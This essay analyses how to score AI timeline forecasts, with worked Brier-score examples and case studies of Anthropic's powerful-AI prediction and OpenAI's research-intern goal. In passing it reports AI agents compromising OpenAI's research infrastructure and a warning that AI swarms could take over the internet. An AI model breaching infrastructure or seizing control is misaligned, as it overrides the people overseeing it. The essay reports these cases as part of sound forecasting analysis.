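Even a perfect forecaster may have to revise often. A commenter under Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. At the start, the average number of rolls needed is 20. After ten failures, an average of 20 more are still needed, so the forecast for the total has risen from 20 to 30. The person rolling the die can predict that the forecast will usually rise, even though it is correct each time.

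The changes balance out on average. The first roll has a 1 in 20 chance of being a one, which brings the forecast down by 19, from 20 to 1. Otherwise it rises by one, to 21. The expected change is

> (1/20) × (−19) + (19/20) × 1 = 0

An honest forecast of an unpredictable event will therefore tend to slip later by small amounts and occasionally jump much earlier. A forecaster has a problem if these changes don't balance. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. AGI didn't arrive in that time, so his median should have slipped later more often. He was probably reacting too slowly to faster progress, much as Zvi complains. But five moves is a small sample, and his next two were later.

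Forecasters can also revise too much. One can check for this on yes/no questions by squaring each change in the stated probability and adding up the squares until the question resolves. If the first forecast was p and the forecaster never changes it in a predictable direction, the total should average p(1 − p), which is the variance of the outcome. For a question that starts at 50%, the average should be 0.25. Twenty-five changes of ten percentage points would add up to that, and so would a single jump from 50% to certainty. A forecaster whose totals are usually much larger is reacting to noise.

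Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution implied a chance of between 10% and 27% that AI would beat top experts before 2028. Suppose it was 15%, and that in November he moved to 50%, the middle of the group's range. The square of that change is 0.12, while the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 15% should total about 0.13 on average, and more than a year would still remain. That is a very large revision, but someone who starts at 15% can reach 50% up to 30% of the time without overreacting, since half of the questions that get there should resolve to "yes". It would take many such jumps, on many questions, to show that the group overreacts.

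### Between one year and silence

Ord recommends giving a wide range. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He thinks a policymaker would sum up such a forecast as "no idea when it will happen", and that this would be closer to the truth than "four years".

A forecaster can avoid being wrong by giving an enormous range. A proper scoring rule for ranges discourages this by penalizing width. For an 80% range, the score is the width in years plus ten times the number of years by which the event falls outside it, and lower is better. If the event happens in 2035, a range of 2028–2050 scores 22 and a range of 2029–2126 scores 97. If it happens in 2060, the narrower range scores 22 + 100 = 122 and the wider one still scores 97. The wide range is therefore worth publishing only if the forecaster is that uncertain.

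Probabilities for several dates are more useful, because some of them can be scored soon. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gives 28% for the present one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A government can plan with those numbers, and a headline writer would have trouble reducing them to one year. They may still be too much for casual conversation, as one person told Ord that even three numbers would confuse most of their friends. For those friends, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

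A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. The November update is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is reasonable for people who are campaigning for a slowdown and hope to make their own forecast irrelevant, but they should say in advance what would count as a slowdown. Otherwise, if no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by 2028, they could call any delayed release a slowdown, and the forecast could never be marked wrong. If a real slowdown occurs, a grader should mark the forecast void, neither right nor wrong.

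"If this, then that" statements can also leave out the year. A commenter on the 2017 essay suggested asking AI researchers what achievement would convince them that AGI was near, and following up when it happened. A government could similarly decide now which AI capability would lead it to require a pause. Such commitments don't depend on anyone's timeline, but they work only if someone can recognise the trigger and it comes early enough to leave time to act.

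Yudkowsky once got experts to make specific predictions without asking them when AGI would arrive. At a conference where most of the panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which AI then scored 50–60%, and was confident that AI would not reach 80–90% in that time. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

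## Companies and campaign groups that make dated claims

Unlike most individual forecasters, an AI company can affect whether its own predictions come true. It can hire people and buy computer chips to speed up the work, or it can slow the work down. According to OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks that summer after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure.

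Organisations also have more to gain or lose from their claims. In February 2026 Amodei warned that if a company's growth forecasts are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt", as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. When Anthropic registered in October to sell shares to the public, it listed his reputation among the risks to investors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Campaign groups need donors and want new laws, and a dated prediction can help or hurt their efforts to get both. Companies and campaigners also often judge for themselves whether their predictions were right.

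### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It wrote on the web page announcing them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

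The web page attributes the date to an essay Amodei published in October 2024. Greenblatt notes in the Redwood Research piece that the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. He takes "will be built during this Administration" to mean perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029. Someone could believe that and still put only a 25% chance on early 2027. The statements may therefore all be consistent, but a reader can't get a single probability from them.

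By "powerful AI", Anthropic means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker would, and work alone for days or weeks. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities:

- carrying out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do it;
- doing virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
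- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the prediction as clearly false. The first is the easiest to check, at least for the companies' own staff. Outsiders may have to wait if a company hasn't released its best system.

Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance and took Anthropic's probability to be 50%. If the prediction fails, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 and Greenblatt's 0.004, but the evidence will favour Greenblatt by only 94 to 50, a little under one bit. If it comes true, the evidence will favour Anthropic by 50 to 6, about three bits.

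To avoid waiting until July 2027, Greenblatt also worked out what should happen first if Anthropic was right. The method was to compress the schedule of *AI 2027* so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027:

| Date | How much AI speeds up research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes, by the time they take an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
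| September 2026 | 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI estimates in its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, which falls short even of the first row. (Anthropic's systems may do better, and the tasks are not quite the same kind.) But Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had guessed that this would require engineers to work about ten times faster, which would put Anthropic beyond the third row. Either AI is helping a great deal with work other than engineering, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

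As of early December 2026, the prediction is still open, though most of "late 2026" has passed. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, so part of the Nobel-level standard already looks satisfied. But Anthropic's share filing still described powerful AI as something to come, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet produce its own successors unaided. The prediction will probably fail. Lifland and colleagues used five methods to forecast a less demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, and only one gave a date before July 2027. The prediction may miss by only months, though, while many other forecasters expected powerful AI to take decades.

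Amodei has meanwhile given looser dates. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* confirms that in his February interview he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. The blog gu-log (2026), which paraphrases the interview, adds that he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving within one to three years. If that means 50% by February 2029, and the chance is the same every month, he was giving it about a 27% chance by July 2027. He was giving only even odds to an event that his company had told the White House "will" happen by about that time.

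He did not present this as a correction. He told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may fairly describe the trend, but a margin of a year or two is too wide for grading a prediction whose window was only about half a year.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates but planned its work around them. The Information still called this a "very specific prediction".

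In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. The company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) had described the goal as an "intern-level research assistant", a phrase that fits this definition but also many others.

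The word "can" doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, so the company's verdict that it met the goal is defensible. But a grader who wanted the system to complete most day-long tasks unaided would have marked the goal as missed, and could have cited OpenAI's own November figures.

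The more basic difficulty is that a goal has no probability attached. Suppose a company announces ten goals, each with a 40% chance of success. It will meet about four, which it can advertise as predictions that came true, and it can describe the other six as ambitious. If it had published a probability of 40% for each goal, its expected Brier score would be 0.24, compared with a worse 0.49 if it had published 90%. Without those probabilities, readers can't distinguish a realistic company from a boastful one, because the list of goals is the same in both cases.

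A company that sets a target it will probably miss could still publish its estimated chance of meeting the target. OpenAI has until March 2028 to do this for the automated researcher, which would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). It could also ask an outside evaluator to set the test and judge the result.

### Who gains from an early or a late date

An early date can attract investors, staff and press coverage. Anthropic is planning a share sale that would value it at $2 trillion, and in its prospectus it promises AI that can outperform top experts in nearly every field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic tells investors it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

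Companies also use early dates to support requests to governments. Anthropic used its 2025 prediction to argue for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, wider use of AI in government, tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of AI models for national security risks. More power and more government customers would help Anthropic's business, though testing might slow it down. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and called for a system in which the government could block the release of unsafe models.

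Distant dates help people who oppose AI regulation, because a danger decades away gives little reason to accept costs now. Campaigners for regulation have an incentive to predict earlier dates. Max Tegmark, president of the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, said in 2025 that humanity was two years away from something it could lose control over.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive for making it, though the motive doesn't make it false. Suppose a company would announce an early date 90% of the time if it believed in that date and 60% of the time if it didn't. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the company believed in the date should raise that to only 27% after the announcement.

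A company's spending is harder to fake than its predictions. Amodei's remark about bankruptcy explained why Anthropic was not buying more computing power, so in February the company was not betting everything on the early date. It has since committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Zvi's count. About $450 billion of that is in cloud contracts that run for seven to ten years, which suggests great confidence in AI but is little evidence of what the company expects by 2027.

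### What officials made of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had said it felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. It set benchmark records, but it had bugs, and OpenAI angered users by briefly withdrawing its older models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, then said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Both statements appear in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review.

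No relevant deadline had passed. Anthropic's prediction had more than a year to run, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* was even further off. But a disappointing model was some evidence against short timelines. Suppose such a disappointment had a 40% chance if AGI was less than three years away and a 70% chance otherwise. Someone who had put the chance of AGI within three years at 50% would then lower it to 36%, which is a real change but far from a disproof.

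The officials also blamed the wrong people. OpenAI had done much of the boasting about GPT-5, but when the model disappointed, the company's critics in the safety movement lost credibility.

Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". The other safety researchers were calmer. Most of those interviewed said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said "Thank God we have more time". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner argued that if AGI were possible within the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

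Russell's reply is a sound defence of his own argument but a weaker defence of the whole movement, because some campaigners, including Tegmark, told the public that the danger was very near. A group that uses a date to create urgency can't fairly call the date irrelevant when critics attack it.

Krishnan's verdict looked worse within a year, after the administration issued an executive order that Amodei described as an incremental move towards a greater role for government in AI. AGI had not arrived, but models that could break into computer systems were enough to change policy.

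### Marcus's charge

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, he writes, and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this may partly explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus also thinks the warnings drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfakes, and that people may ignore new warnings when real AGI comes.

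If early dates bring in money and provoke a race, as these complaints say, they do so whether or not they are right. But people will stop listening only if the dates turn out to be wrong, and Marcus assumes they will. In a draft from summer 2025, he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", partly because he saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists. That reason no longer holds after the Navier–Stokes result, though the timelines can't be proved wrong until 2028.

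Marcus doesn't estimate how much investment the warnings caused. AI companies promoted themselves heavily, and by mid-2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year, so both companies would probably have grown very fast without the warnings. His point about governments is more plausible, because officials had fewer products to judge by in 2025 and relied more on experts. Marcus agrees with Toner that society should work much harder on safety even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away.

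### Predictions that change the outcome

Marcus is describing a self-fulfilling prediction, one that becomes more likely because people believe it. If talk of AGI by 2027 brings in money, and the money buys chips, AGI may come sooner. His two claims are therefore in tension, because the more the warnings accelerated AI, the less wrong their dates will be. Amodei similarly calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it may give up on preventing doom.

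When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents and take over the internet with it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If companies tighten their security and no takeover happens by September 2027, critics may say he was wrong and supporters may credit his warning with preventing it, but neither group will have much evidence.

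A single probability can't account for this. Suppose a government will require safety tests only if a trusted campaign group puts the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 at 30% or more. The group believes the chance is 40% without tests and 5% with them. If it publishes 40%, the government requires tests and the chance falls to 5%. If it publishes 5%, the government doesn't require them and the chance stays at 40%. Whichever figure the group publishes will be wrong.

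The Brier score doesn't reward honesty here either, because the proof that it does assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. The group expects a score of 0.17 if it says 40% and 0.36 if it says 5%. Its best expected score is 0.11, which it gets by saying 30%, the lowest forecast that triggers the tests, although this matches neither of the group's beliefs.

### Stating both probabilities in advance

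The group should instead publish both numbers: 40% if the government does nothing and 5% if it requires the tests. A grader then scores only the one whose condition came about. Here are the Brier scores for the group and for a sceptic who thinks the chance is 5% either way:

| What happens | Group | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, no accident | 0.16 | **0.0025** |
| No tests, accident | **0.36** | 0.90 |
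| Tests, no accident | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Tests, accident | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the government follows the advice, the group and the sceptic get the same score whatever happens, because they disagreed only about a world without tests. A critic who applies the 40% to a world with tests would give the group a score of 0.16 for a prediction it never made. But the group can't claim to have saved anyone either. If its numbers are right and tests never cause accidents, the tests prevent an accident in 35 cases out of 100, while 95 cases out of 100 end without one. The tests would then be the reason for 37% of the cases without an accident. If the sceptic is right, they would be the reason for none of them.

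A group that badly wants the tests could exploit this by publishing 90% instead of 40%, because nobody will ever score that number if the exaggeration persuades the government to require them. One partial remedy is to add a prediction that can be scored only if the advice is followed, such as a 70% chance that mandatory tests will find a dangerous flaw in at least one model within a year. Another is to make the same forecast for many countries or companies, since some will take the advice and others won't. Comparing the two groups could mislead, though, because governments may act first where the danger is greatest.

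Conditions such as the deliberate slowdown in the AI Futures Project's November forecast also need exact definitions. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on such models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If a campaign group had predicted what would happen "if OpenAI slows down", one grader could say that OpenAI had slowed down and another that it hadn't. Amodei's June essay has the same weakness. He wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the steady gains from adding computing power, continue for "a year or two longer". If powerful AI doesn't arrive, he could say that the scaling laws didn't continue.

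A version of Anthropic's prediction that allows for all this might read:

> The chance that AI can carry out AI research with virtually no human help by 30 June 2027 is 50% if no law or safety decision halts Anthropic's training of new models for more than 60 days in total, and 20% if one does.

The percentages are invented. Counting the 60 days would require a stated rule for partial halts, such as including any day when training uses less than half its usual computing power. Because Anthropic can halt its own training whenever it likes, someone outside the company should decide which of the two numbers to score.
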